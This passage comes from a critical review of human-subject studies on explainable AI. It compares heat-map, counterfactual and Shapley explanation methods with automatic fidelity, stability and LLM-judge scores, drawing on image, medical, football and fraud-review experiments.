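In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence. Participants decided whether each label was right. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Another group saw a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. Another saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

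The researchers estimated each group's accuracy on the usual mix of ImageNet photographs. An automatic rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and its confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who saw any of the three kinds of heat map did about 6 to 8 points better than the automatic rule. One of the three maps ignored the classifier. Its users tended to reject more labels, so they may have reached a similar result in a different way. But a benefit that people can also get from a map unconnected to the classifier isn't evidence that fidelity helped them.

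The ranking also changed with the subject. The table gives average accuracy on a deliberately harder mix, in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong and half of the wrong labels came from images altered to fool the classifier.

| What people saw besides the label and its confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
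| Conspicuous-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Among the heat maps, Extremal Perturbation had the highest average on ImageNet, though the difference wasn't significant, and the lowest on dog breeds, where its users did significantly worse than people without an explanation. The similar images were the most helpful explanation on ImageNet but significantly harmful on dog breeds. The researchers suggest that lay people know everyday objects well enough to use the extra evidence but can't tell similar breeds apart.

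One study tested computed scores by measuring how well each Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation map matched a box that a person had drawn around the object. One of the three scores, intersection over union, divides the area that the map and the box share by the total area they cover. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, its correlation with people's accuracy on the same images was 0.22, and the correlations for the other two scores were 0.15 and 0.21. For Grad-CAM on dog images, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

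Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that common automatic scores predict human performance poorly, but it doesn't show that fidelity is a poor predictor. The scores they used measure localisation, which is whether the map highlights the object, so a faithful map will score badly if the classifier relies on the background. The analysis also covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. "Accuracy" there means accepting a correct label, so the correlations don't show whether better maps help people catch errors.

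The human answers were also very noisy. Each participant judged 30 images from a set of 450, so only about two people saw each image with each kind of map. If the average of two answers had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.22. People often gave the right answer even when the map missed most of the object, probably because they could see the object themselves.

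In Biessmann and Refiano's *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), the task was even further from understanding a classifier. Sixty-two people judged whether partly masked faces in photographs were happy or angry. The visible pixels were those that one of three methods rated most important to an emotion classifier, and their share rose in ten steps from 5% to 60%. The researchers also ran the classifier on the same masked images, which gives a computed score similar to insertion.

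People recognised the emotion best with Guided Backpropagation, then layer-wise relevance propagation (which traces the output back through the network), and worst with the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The classifier's accuracy did not rank the methods consistently, and at some steps the plain gradient was best.

The human ranking is clear, but it mainly reflects how well the visible pixels depict a face. An edge drawing of a smile is easy to recognise whether or not the classifier uses those edges. Each face also appeared once with every method and was always recognisable by the last step, so participants may have remembered some of the answers. The random order prevents this from favouring one method, but remembered answers could make the differences between methods look smaller. Biessmann and Refiano call the two kinds of score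 "not correlated" in the paper's full title, but their main evidence is a comparison of rankings, with no correlation coefficient. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, a 2019 preprint, states the same conclusion in almost the same words, so it should not count as an independent replication.

### Whole methods differ in too many ways

Baer and colleagues object that the methods in these comparisons also differ in appearance, sparsity and complexity, so a difference in human results can't be attributed to fidelity. Colin and colleagues' data support the objection. They estimated the complexity of each map by compressing it as a JPEG file. The simplest maps were the most useful with the huskies and wolves, but there was no clear pattern with the leaves.

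Kares and colleagues also presented each method's maps differently. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME maps over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation maps with no photograph behind them. Grad-CAM users could therefore see which part of the object a patch covered without looking back and forth. The original photograph appeared above every map, which reduces the problem. Kares and colleagues add that the effect may be small because the groups gave similar trust and satisfaction ratings. That argument is weak, since they also found that ratings and performance can diverge.

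Statistical adjustment can't solve this with so few methods. A model with separate effects for fidelity and complexity has three parameters, including the intercept, so it will normally fit the averages of three methods perfectly even if neither property has any effect. Researchers can instead convert every method's output to a common format, such as the same number of highlighted patches over the same photograph, but this tests only part of each method. Colin and colleagues argue against simplifying explanations for a test, because users of the real method have to cope with its complexity. Their approach suits a bank choosing between finished products, while the common format suits a researcher who wants to know whether fidelity matters.

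The narrow range of scores is another limitation. Insertion scores in Kares and colleagues' study ranged only from 0.85 to 0.90, and nobody knows whether people can notice a difference of that size. Nguyen and colleagues dropped three methods, including SHAP, after a pilot because their maps looked too noisy to be useful. That is sensible for a study of practical tools, but doing so may have excluded the methods that would have differed most in how much they helped people.

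### More methods, but no task

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues compared far more methods in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024; published by AAAI in 2026). Twenty-four trained annotators gave about 633,000 ratings to explanations from 20 methods. They rated whether each explanation was easy to understand, could be trusted, and matched how they would explain the class themselves. They also saw explanations of altered images and rated how much the explanation had changed, so in this study people could see the instability that a stability score measures.

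Annotators generally preferred heat maps to explanations that list concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings from an explanation and its class label. The program doesn't examine the classifier, so it can't detect when a convincing map misrepresents the classifier. They therefore propose using its score alongside fidelity scores. The twenty methods give a much better basis for comparing rankings, but the human results are opinions, and annotators didn't use the explanations to make decisions.

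*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) compares a new computed score with a list of sentiment words that people compiled, and compares explanation maps with image regions that people marked. Although the title calls the validation human-centred, no one uses the explanations in it. Comparing against such references tests plausibility.

### Trust and confidence in these comparisons

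| Study | Performance with the explanation | Predicting the model | Decision confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biessmann and Refiano | Yes | No | Indirectly | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Colin and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kares and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | No | No | No | In the explanation only |

The researchers in these five studies did not ask participants how sure they were of each decision. Biessmann and Refiano came closest by counting how often participants answered "I don't know". Participants gave this answer most often with the gradient and least often with Guided Backpropagation, which matched the accuracy ranking. But participants were unsure about a half-hidden face, whereas an operator normally sees the whole case.

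Kares and colleagues' null result for trust is fairly informative because their 95% intervals rule out differences in trust in the classifier of more than about 0.4 points on the five-point scale between Grad-CAM and either alternative. Each participant saw only one method. In an earlier study that Kares and colleagues cite, 20 people ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. Operators usually work with one explainer at a time, so showing each participant a single method is closer to their situation.

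### What holds up despite the objections

Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so an uninformative score would match the human ranking by chance one time in six. These studies therefore can't establish that fidelity is unrelated to human performance, let alone that it is harmful. They also don't support strong claims about the size or direction of a correlation.

How useful an explanation method is depends on the task. In one study, Grad-CAM raised people's ability to predict the husky classifier's output by about a third but didn't help in the fox task. In another, similar training images helped people with everyday objects but hurt their performance with dog breeds. Both studies assigned people to methods at random, and the finding uses only human results, so flaws in the computed scores can't explain it. A bank that picks a method from a published ranking on photographs has little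 reason to expect the same ranking on card payments.

Second, people can perform better with a heat map that has nothing to do with the model. Nguyen and colleagues' map of conspicuous objects is a real counterpart to the system with rigged highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Colin and colleagues' map of what catches the eye didn't help when people had to predict the model's output unaided, with usefulness scores between 0.94 and 1.02. A comparison of methods should therefore include a map that doesn't depend on the model, and a task in which that map can't help participants.

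## Studies that correlate scores and ratings explanation by explanation

A comparison of three explainers gives three data points, however many people take part. A researcher who scores each explanation and collects ratings of each one can have dozens or hundreds of data points, and can test whether people give higher ratings to explanations with better scores.

### Seven scores for counterfactual explanations

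Liedeker and colleagues tested this on 85 counterfactual explanations from three public datasets. The models classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, sorted people into seven obesity levels, and predicted heart disease. For each case, a search program looked for a counterfactual that resembled real data. The researchers computed seven scores for each counterfactual.

| Score | What it measures |
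|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes |
| Closeness | Average distance from the altered case to its five nearest training cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other |
| Oracle score | Probability the model gives the new class, times the probability a second model gives it |
| Trust score | Distance from the altered case to the nearest other class, divided by its distance to the new class |
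| Completeness | Share of the SHAP importance of the top five features that belongs to the changed features |

Suppose a counterfactual lowers a payment from €900 to €240 and changes nothing else. Its sparsity is 1. If the altered payment is at a distance of 2 from similar legitimate payments and 6 from the nearest frauds, its trust score is 3. This score is calculated only from distances to training data and doesn't measure anyone's trust. If the amount has a SHAP importance of 0.40 and the top five features total 0.80, completeness is 0.5.

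None of the seven scores measures fidelity directly. Completeness comes closest because it compares the changes with SHAP, but a counterfactual can be true without changing the most important features. The study had no stability score either. The researchers kept only counterfactuals that changed the model's output, so every explanation was true of the model. The study therefore tests whether other computed qualities matter to people when the explanation is already correct.

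The 167 participants, recruited online, each rated 12 counterfactuals. They saw the original and altered cases in a table with the changes highlighted, and rated whether the model's predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings were closely related (an alpha of 0.88), so the researchers averaged them into one quality score. That score partly reflects opinions of the model, because the first rating is about its prediction. Participants made no decisions of their own and didn't rate their confidence.

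### Correlations that change with the dataset

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with combined quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. The trust correlation remains significant after correction for seven tests, but its 95% confidence interval is wide (about 0.10 to 0.49). The explanations also come from three datasets, and differences between the datasets could account for some of the correlation.

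The separate results were very different:

| Dataset | Explanations | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64 for sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness |
| Obesity levels | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52 for diversity, trust score and completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

Diversity correlated negatively with satisfaction and combined quality for mushrooms but positively for obesity levels. Even the weakest of these correlations, −0.38 for mushrooms and 0.37 for obesity levels, differ by about 2.9 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Opposite correlations largely cancel when the datasets are pooled, which helps explain why diversity looked irrelevant overall. Liedeker and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, since the obesity model has seven and the other two models have two each. With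 only three datasets, they can't separate the number of classes from other differences in subject matter.

The direction of the correlations is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so a low number is a good rating. The researchers interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. This interpretation is right only if they first reversed the ratings, which they don't mention doing. If they didn't, people preferred more and larger changes, and counterfactuals with higher trust scores got worse ratings overall.

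The published averages appear to be on the original scale. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which on that scale would make it the best-rated quality, as one would expect for a short table with the changes highlighted. On a reversed scale, the same average would mean that participants found the tables hard to understand. The researchers could still have reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations, so developers can't yet use the study to decide whether to show people shorter counterfactuals. Reversing the ratings would not change the sizes of the correlations or the contrast between mushrooms and obesity.

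The null result for heart disease is only weak evidence that scores and ratings are unrelated, because a correlation across 25 explanations has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant. The explanations' combined quality ratings also varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.20 on the four-point scale, perhaps because one search program produced all the explanations. Individual raters agreed only weakly, which would have further reduced the correlations.

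### Combining the scores

Several scores might predict ratings together even if each predicts them poorly alone. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of their seven scores with five kinds of predictive model, for each dataset and rating. On explanations held out from training, the predictions were usually worse than guessing the average rating. The mean R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five.

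They illustrate the pattern with satisfaction ratings for heart disease. Random forests did better than guessing the average with 95 of the 127 combinations of scores, and the best combination, which used three scores, reached an R² of 0.33. They call this case representative, but it is better than usual, since the mean R² for random forests was 0.07 here. The 0.33 would probably fall on new data, because it is the best of 127 attempts, each tested on groups of only five explanations.

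The researchers conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the scores and what people value. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that none of the seven scores worked as a general substitute for ratings across three subjects. A score could still be useful within one subject, and the mushroom results are a reason to test that with more explanations.

### Ratings of heat maps

Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) found much stronger correlations in *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*. They distorted 300 photographs with noise, blur or changes in brightness, and explained a classifier's output on each with three methods, producing 900 heat maps. Thirty-one people rated the maps from "bad" to "excellent", and the researchers excluded two whose ratings were far from the rest. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with insertion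 and 0.44 with deletion.

A lower deletion area is better, so the positive correlation with deletion means that the maps people liked more tended to do worse on it, unless Yu and colleagues reversed the score, which they don't mention. But they treat both correlations as limited agreement between people and scores.

The classifier's confidence could explain both results. Suppose it gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on a clear photograph and 0.3 on a badly blurred one. The insertion and deletion curves will both tend to be higher for the clear photograph, whatever the heat map shows. People also gave higher average ratings when the classifier was right (2.9 to 3.2 across the three methods) than when it was wrong (1.9 to 2.1). If the classifier was usually more confident when it was right, ratings would rise with the areas under both curves even if people couldn't tell a faithful map from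 an unfaithful one.

The study's data could be used to test this, because every photograph has three maps. Comparing ratings and scores only among maps of the same photograph would remove the effect of the classifier's confidence. The researchers report separate correlations for each method, but these don't remove that effect.

The instructions also shaped the ratings. The researchers told participants that a map was good if the classifier was right and the map highlighted the relevant object, or if the classifier was wrong and the map highlighted something else. Participants could follow this rule without knowing which parts of the image the classifier used. The ratings therefore measure a map's plausibility, given whether the classifier was right or wrong.

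### Comparison with human gaze

Another way to compare a heat map with human judgement is to record where people look. The recordings give a gaze map, in which areas that people look at more have higher values. A program can then correlate the two maps pixel by pixel. It can also rescale both so that their values add up to 1 and measure the overlap:

similarity = sum over pixels of the smaller of the two values

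For a picture divided into four areas, a heat map of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and a gaze map of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) have a similarity of 0.9.

High similarity to a gaze map can't establish fidelity, because a program that ignored the classifier and returned the gaze map itself would score a perfect 1. According to Yu and colleagues, Xu-Darme and colleagues found in 2023 that gaze-based scores did not correlate with deletion. That is unsurprising if gaze-based scores measure plausibility and deletion measures something closer to fidelity.

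Gaze may also be a poor measure of usefulness. If a fraud analyst usually reads the amount and the country first, a chart highlighting those fields would match her gaze. A chart highlighting an unusual delivery address would score lower, though it might be the one that helped her find the fraud.

### Scores learned from human ratings

If existing formulas don't predict people's ratings of explanations, a researcher can train a program to predict them. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) did this with ULER, which they describe in *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*. If ULER predicts too low a rating for an explanation, the AI system shows neither the explanation nor its prediction and leaves the case to a person.

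The training data came from 175 people who watch and play football. Each saw 30 shots with the positions of the players, a model's estimate of the probability of scoring, and arrows showing how five features (such as the distance to goal) raised or lowered that estimate. Participants rated how consistent the explanation was with their own explanation of the estimate, and marked any features they thought the model had used wrongly. Each of the 1,050 explanations received five ratings.

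The researchers use the marked features to create extra training examples. If people approved of an explanation overall but objected to one feature, the program slightly changes that feature's value and keeps the approval. If they disapproved, it changes only the values of features they had accepted and keeps the disapproval. In simulated tests, this improved results by about 2%.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. ULER reached 0.63 on the football ratings. An adapted version of the rating predictor by Kazmierczak and colleagues reached 0.51, but the original was designed for images, and the researchers had to remove part of it to use it with tables of numbers.

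An AUROC of 0.63 is modest, and it may be optimistic because the researchers removed explanations on which raters strongly disagreed, leaving 718. A deployed system would also have to handle explanations like those removed. The researchers expect better results when a single expert supplies the ratings, because those would be more consistent. This is plausible, but the high scores they use for comparison come from simulated experts.

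Stradiotti and colleagues say their experiments show that fidelity and stability can't anticipate whether users will agree with an explanation, but they tested those scores only on benchmark data with simulated ratings. A second model's SHAP explanation stood in for an expert's opinion, and an explanation counted as bad if its correlation with that stand-in was below 0.25. A perfectly faithful explanation would therefore count as bad whenever the two models weighted the features too differently. The AUROC of the fidelity score ranged from 0.42 on credit-card data to 0.86 on data about customers leaving a company. These results reflect how often one model's explanations resemble another's, so they don't establish whether fidelity predicts people's ratings.

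### Rewarding plausibility

A program that learns from people's approval will learn to give plausible explanations high scores. In the football study, participants were asked directly whether the explanation matched their own. They didn't test the model, so their answers aren't evidence of how it reached its estimate.

The risk is greatest when the model is flawed. ULER will pass the case to a person, as it should, if the explanation reveals the flaw, but it will show the explanation if a faulty explainer has hidden the flaw.

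A later version of the work partly addresses this by considering fidelity and stability as well as plausibility. One of its benchmarks, which uses data on people who may reoffend, shows why this is necessary. The simulated rater accepts an explanation only if it gives no importance to sex or race. If the model uses race, the rater therefore rejects an accurate explanation and accepts one that conceals the use of race. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students responded much like this simulated rater. A fidelity check should reject the misleading explanation, provided the fidelity score works.

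Combining the measures into one number brings back some of the problem, because high plausibility could make up for low fidelity. It is safer to set a minimum for fidelity and rank only the explanations that meet it.

### Automated judges of text explanations

Explanations in words are harder to score by formula. For a time, researchers mainly scored them by comparing them with explanations written by experts. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, tested eleven automatic scores on 30 medical explanations by GPT-4. People with medical or healthcare degrees rated how complete, correct and relevant each explanation was. The 33 correlations between scores and ratings ranged from −0.37 to 0.32. With 30 explanations, only the −0.37 was large enough to be significant, and chance alone would be expected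 to produce one or two such results among 33 correlations.

In the same study, a weak medical model often copied text from the question instead of explaining the answer, yet it scored best on a measure of consistency with the question.

For three of the eleven scores, a language model graded the explanation, a technique known as LLM-as-a-judge that has since become common. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. The five from industry said automated judges are almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text because collecting human ratings takes too long.

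Recent judges can be very accurate on questions with checkable answers. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of why a system denied a request. If a denial has several reasons, an explanation can truthfully name one and still be useless, because fixing that one leaves the others in place. The researchers asked three judges whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

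The wording of the prompt also affected how well the ratings predicted outcomes. Luna's ratings of overall quality predicted whether the advice would work with an AUROC of 0.94 when the prompt first asked about the outcome, and 0.89 when it asked only about quality. A developer who needs to know whether advice works would do better to ask the judge about that directly.

Agreement with human opinion is much less consistent. The most favourable results come from *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), which covers explanations of image classifications. Across 192 items, the judge's specificity scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with average human ratings. The paper also reports "strong practical alignment" between the judge and people on conciseness (0.92) and comprehensibility (0.90). In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of software failures,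 judges agreed well with people about causes and suggested actions but less well about brevity. The 12 participants also disagreed with each other about brevity, so no judge could have matched them all. The study used only 24 explanations, so the differences between criteria are uncertain.

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between three judges' scores and the ratings in a user study. The highest correlation was 0.498 (p = 0.100). These figures imply only about 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a useful relationship. The disagreement among the judges is more worrying, because a developer's ranking of explanations would depend on which judge she chose. Two of the judges correlated at 0.86 on trustworthiness, but the third had almost no correlation with either.

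*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared judges with a legal expert on passages meant to explain court decisions. Agreement was fair at best, and the researchers consider even that estimate unreliable because it is based on 30 documents and one expert. The judges also often disagreed with each other about the same document.

People and language model judges may also give similar ratings simply because both favor longer explanations. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports that explanation length correlated with ratings at 0.46 for people and 0.51 for language models. If length were the only thing that affected both, their ratings would still correlate at about 0.23 (0.46 × 0.51). Researchers validating a judge should therefore check that it predicts human ratings better than word count does.

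Most of this evidence is about text. *XAI-Arena* (2026) proposes using language models to judge explanations from separate explanation methods, and notes that earlier research on such judges had not focused on this use. In an early example, from the later version of Stradiotti and colleagues' work, a small language model graded lists of SHAP values. It was prompted to ignore the prediction and consider only whether the explanation was plausible and well grounded, so it had no way to detect an unfaithful explanation.

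### How people use the scores

Scores can also affect decisions directly if users see them. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested this with models that answer questions about images. It used two scores: visual fidelity, the share of an explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms, and contrastiveness, how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. Users judged whether the model's answer was right without seeing the image. On one dataset, showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%.

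This is good evidence that a score can help people calibrate their reliance, but visual fidelity measures whether an explanation's claims are true of the image, not whether they are faithful to the model. Users couldn't check those claims themselves, so an analyst who could open the full payment record might gain much less from such a score.

The scores can also mislead. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic rather than competitive. One score, which measures whether an explanation mentions the relevant things in the image, was a perfect 1.0 because the explanation mentioned both animals. Contrastiveness was more informative. The explanation supported "competitive" at 0.995 and "symbiotic" at 0.915, so the model's wrong answer had only 0.479 of the total support.

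In another example, the model said that a black shirt was white. Contrastiveness was nearly zero, which seems right for a bad explanation, but the score may have had little to do with the explanation's quality. The program hides the possible answers before it calculates contrastiveness. Here the possible answers were the colours, and hiding them left almost nothing to support any answer.

One practitioner interviewed by Hossain and colleagues said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." Comparing scores with one's own judgment is a sensible first check, but it could lead someone to dismiss a correct warning about a convincing explanation. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a tool that shows how each score was calculated and lets users filter explanations by several scores at once. Using the tool for ten minutes, 16 researchers and practitioners flagged an average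 of 2.44 possible problems, compared with 1.69 using a spreadsheet-style display of the same information (p = .04). Hossain and colleagues didn't verify that the flagged problems were real. Participants said the tool helped them understand how well the scores worked, but their trust in the scores did not differ significantly between the tool and the spreadsheet-style display.

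## Studies of operators at operational tasks

Most participants in the studies so far judged photographs, tweets or tables from outside their own work. Operators have training, a record to consult and some idea of what a normal case looks like. The study closest to these conditions is the fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who also scored the charts for fidelity and stability.

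### Eight versions of one chart

The screen stayed the same, and only the definition of an absent feature changed. Besides the risk score and the four bars, reviewers saw short sentences that a program wrote from the bars, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the case's raw data. For comparison, some cases came without an explanation.

Suppose the program has to compute the model's output for a €900 payment at 2 a.m. with the amount and the hour absent. The zero baseline sets both to zero, and the mean baseline sets them to their averages. The uniform variant draws each at random from its whole range, so a very large amount is as likely as a small one. The marginal variant copies both values from one randomly chosen past payment. The joint-marginal variant copies them from two different payments, which breaks any link between amount and hour. The conditional variant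 copies them from past payments that resemble this one in its other features. The counterfactual variant uses an altered version of the payment that gets a different output, and the filtered conditional variant uses past payments whose risk scores fall in a chosen range.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of features. With 54 features, there are about 18 quadrillion combinations, and a live fraud system has only milliseconds to respond. The researchers therefore trained a neural network for each variant to estimate the values in one step, and checked the estimates against a slower, more accurate calculation.

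The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, only one of which contained card payments. The others covered maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans and income. Five participants were professional fraud analysts. Two-thirds of the group already knew Shapley explanations, but at most 38% of those who worked on any one dataset said they knew its subject.

| Variant | Confidence | Clarity | Accuracy | Instability (average rank, low is better) | Leading feature matches the slower calculation |
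|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.20 | 0.57 | 1.04 | 4.10 | 90% |
| Mean baseline | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 5.21 | 83% |
| Uniform | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 2.81 | 86% |
| Marginal | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 3.66 | 80% |
| Joint-marginal | 1.20 | 1.52 | 1.19 | 3.51 | 82% |
| Conditional | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.99 | 4.73 | 63% |
| Counterfactual | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 5.21 | 53% |
| Filtered conditional | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 6.77 | 90% |

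The confidence and accuracy columns give odds ratios relative to cases without an explanation. The clarity column compares each variant with the average, because reviewers could rate clarity only when they had an explanation.

### Higher confidence without a measurable gain in accuracy

The conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline charts raised confidence, and all three results remain significant after Holm's correction for eight variants. If a reviewer answers "strong" on 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises that share to 51%. The uniform charts had the same layout but left confidence almost unchanged, so seeing a chart was not enough to raise confidence.

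No variant changed accuracy significantly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations raise confidence without improving decisions, and warn of a severe risk of automation bias.

The confidence result is solid, but the accuracy result is much less precise. For the conditional charts, the published standard error gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. If reviewers were right on 70% of cases without an explanation, their accuracy with these charts could be from 61% to 77%. The study therefore can't rule out a gain of seven points, which would matter a great deal to a bank.

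Whether the extra confidence was unjustified also depends on how confident reviewers were at the start. People who underrate their own decisions become better calibrated when their confidence rises. Because the study used only three verbal labels, its results can't show whether the increase corrected underconfidence or produced overconfidence.

The published results don't show whether people followed the model more often when it was wrong. Reviewers were much less accurate on cases where the model's score was further from the truth (an odds ratio of 0.19). They may have followed the score, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model. The researchers have released each review, with the decision and the model's output, so anyone could check whether reviewers accepted wrong outputs more often when a chart accompanied them.

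Reviewers found the joint-marginal charts clearest, but these had no significant effect on confidence. The zero-baseline charts were the most confusing and added about 16% to the median review time. A bank that wants readable charts with little risk of inflating confidence might reasonably start with the joint-marginal variant. The paper's advice is harder to follow because it recommends the conditional variant for clarity but warns against it for its effect on confidence.

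The professionals worked about 12% faster than the other participants at the median. They were not significantly more accurate (0.94) or more confident (1.10). This may be weak evidence about expertise, since knowing card fraud is of limited help in judging a pregnancy or a home-equity loan. The published model also has only a single overall term for professionals, so it doesn't show whether a conditional chart raises their confidence as much as it raises other participants'. With only five professionals, an estimate of that difference would be very rough.

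### Whether the scores predicted the answers

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether each case's scores predicted clarity and confidence, controlling for difficulty, model error and experience. The fidelity and stability scores were not positively associated with either. Sparsity, the degree to which a few features account for most of the attribution, was negatively associated with confidence. The researchers conclude that such scores are useful for debugging but can't replace studies of behaviour.

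The scores and the reviewers were not responding to the same object, however. A program calculated the scores from the attributions of all features, while reviewers saw only the top four. The sparsity measure shows how much this can matter:

sparsity ratio = (sum of the absolute attributions) / √(sum of the squared attributions)

Suppose one payment has attributions of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and zero for its other 50 features. The ratio is 0.75/0.461, or about 1.6. A second payment has the same top four attributions, but 25 of its other features have +0.01 and 25 have −0.01. These small contributions cancel, so the risk score can be the same, but the ratio rises to 1.25/0.466, or about 2.7. The bars on the two screens are identical, so no reviewer could respond to the difference. A study that includes many such differences will find a weaker association than one that scores only the visible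 bars. The problem is smallest for the maternal-health data, which has six features.

The negative result for sparsity is ambiguous because a lower ratio means a sparser explanation. If the researchers entered the ratio in their model unreversed, a negative coefficient means that confidence was higher with sparser explanations. If they reversed it first, confidence was lower with sparser explanations, which is how they interpret the result. The paper doesn't mention a reversal. The results for deletion and sensitivity are unclear for the same reason, because lower is better for both. If a score for which lower is better was not reversed, the lack of a positive association would not be evidence against it.

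The deletion formula, which is based on the model's uncertainty, has a difficulty of its own:

deletion = 1 − average over k of [ H(k) − H(0) ] / [ H(d) − H(0) ]

H(k) is the model's uncertainty (its entropy) after the program removes the top k features, and d is the number of features. A model with two possible outputs is as uncertain at a risk of 0.90 as at 0.10. If a payment's risk is 0.90 and would be 0.10 with all features removed, the denominator is zero. If it would be 0.12 instead, a step at which the risk passes through 0.50 adds a term of about 9 to the average. These terms should normally lie between 0 and 1. The published averages lie between 0.11 and 0.20, so the program may handle such cases separately. If it doesn't, the payments that look most clearly fraudulent could have the least reliable explanation scores.

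Some of the charts were also poor estimates of the variant they represented. The neural network's leading feature matched that of the slower calculation only 53% of the time for the counterfactual variant and 63% for the conditional variant. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the estimates as accurate across variants and attribute the differences between variants to their definitions. That is reasonable for the zero baseline, which matched 90% of the time. But the conditional and counterfactual charts raised confidence most, and their longest bar often marked the wrong feature under the variant's own definition. The extra confidence may have come from some quirk of the estimates, although the mean baseline is evidence against this, since it raised confidence nearly as much with a match of 83%.

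### An apparent link between instability and confidence

The published averages allow one more calculation, which is not in the paper. Each variant has an average rank for sensitivity, the study's measure of instability, and an odds ratio for confidence. Ranking the eight variants on both gives:

| Variant | Instability (1 = most stable) | Confidence (1 = lowest) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 |
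| Joint-marginal | 2 | 3.5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 2 |
| Zero baseline | 4 | 3.5 |
| Conditional | 5 | 8 |
| Mean baseline | 6.5 | 6 |
| Counterfactual | 6.5 | 7 |
| Filtered conditional | 8 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation is about 0.73. Confidence was higher for less stable variants, the opposite of what a developer who optimises stability would hope for.

This correlation is very weak evidence. With eight points, its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.95, and leaving out the uniform variant lowers it to 0.60. The instability ranks are also averages over ten combinations of dataset and model, and they varied widely across combinations.

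This pair was also chosen after the numbers were known. The study compares variants on five properties of the explanations, and if all five were unrelated to confidence and to each other, the chance of at least one significant correlation would still be about 23%. The fidelity scores show how easily such a search can support opposite conclusions. Across the same eight variants, confidence was higher with worse deletion scores (0.63) but also with better insertion scores (0.42).

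It is also unclear how instability could have made reviewers more confident, since they never saw the altered cases used to measure it. A variant that reacts strongly to small changes might also tend to produce one long, decisive-looking bar, and reviewers might have been responding to that bar. To test this, a researcher would have to compare charts of the same case and record what the four bars looked like.

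### Drone alerts and loan applications

In the drone study by Nguyen and colleagues, 57 people checked alerts from a system that detects attacks on drone networks. The researchers call them operators, but participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, not with drones. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another had a dashboard with SHAP charts, counterfactuals, plots of each feature's general effect and a tool for trying altered values. The last group could ask a language model about the same material and got written answers.

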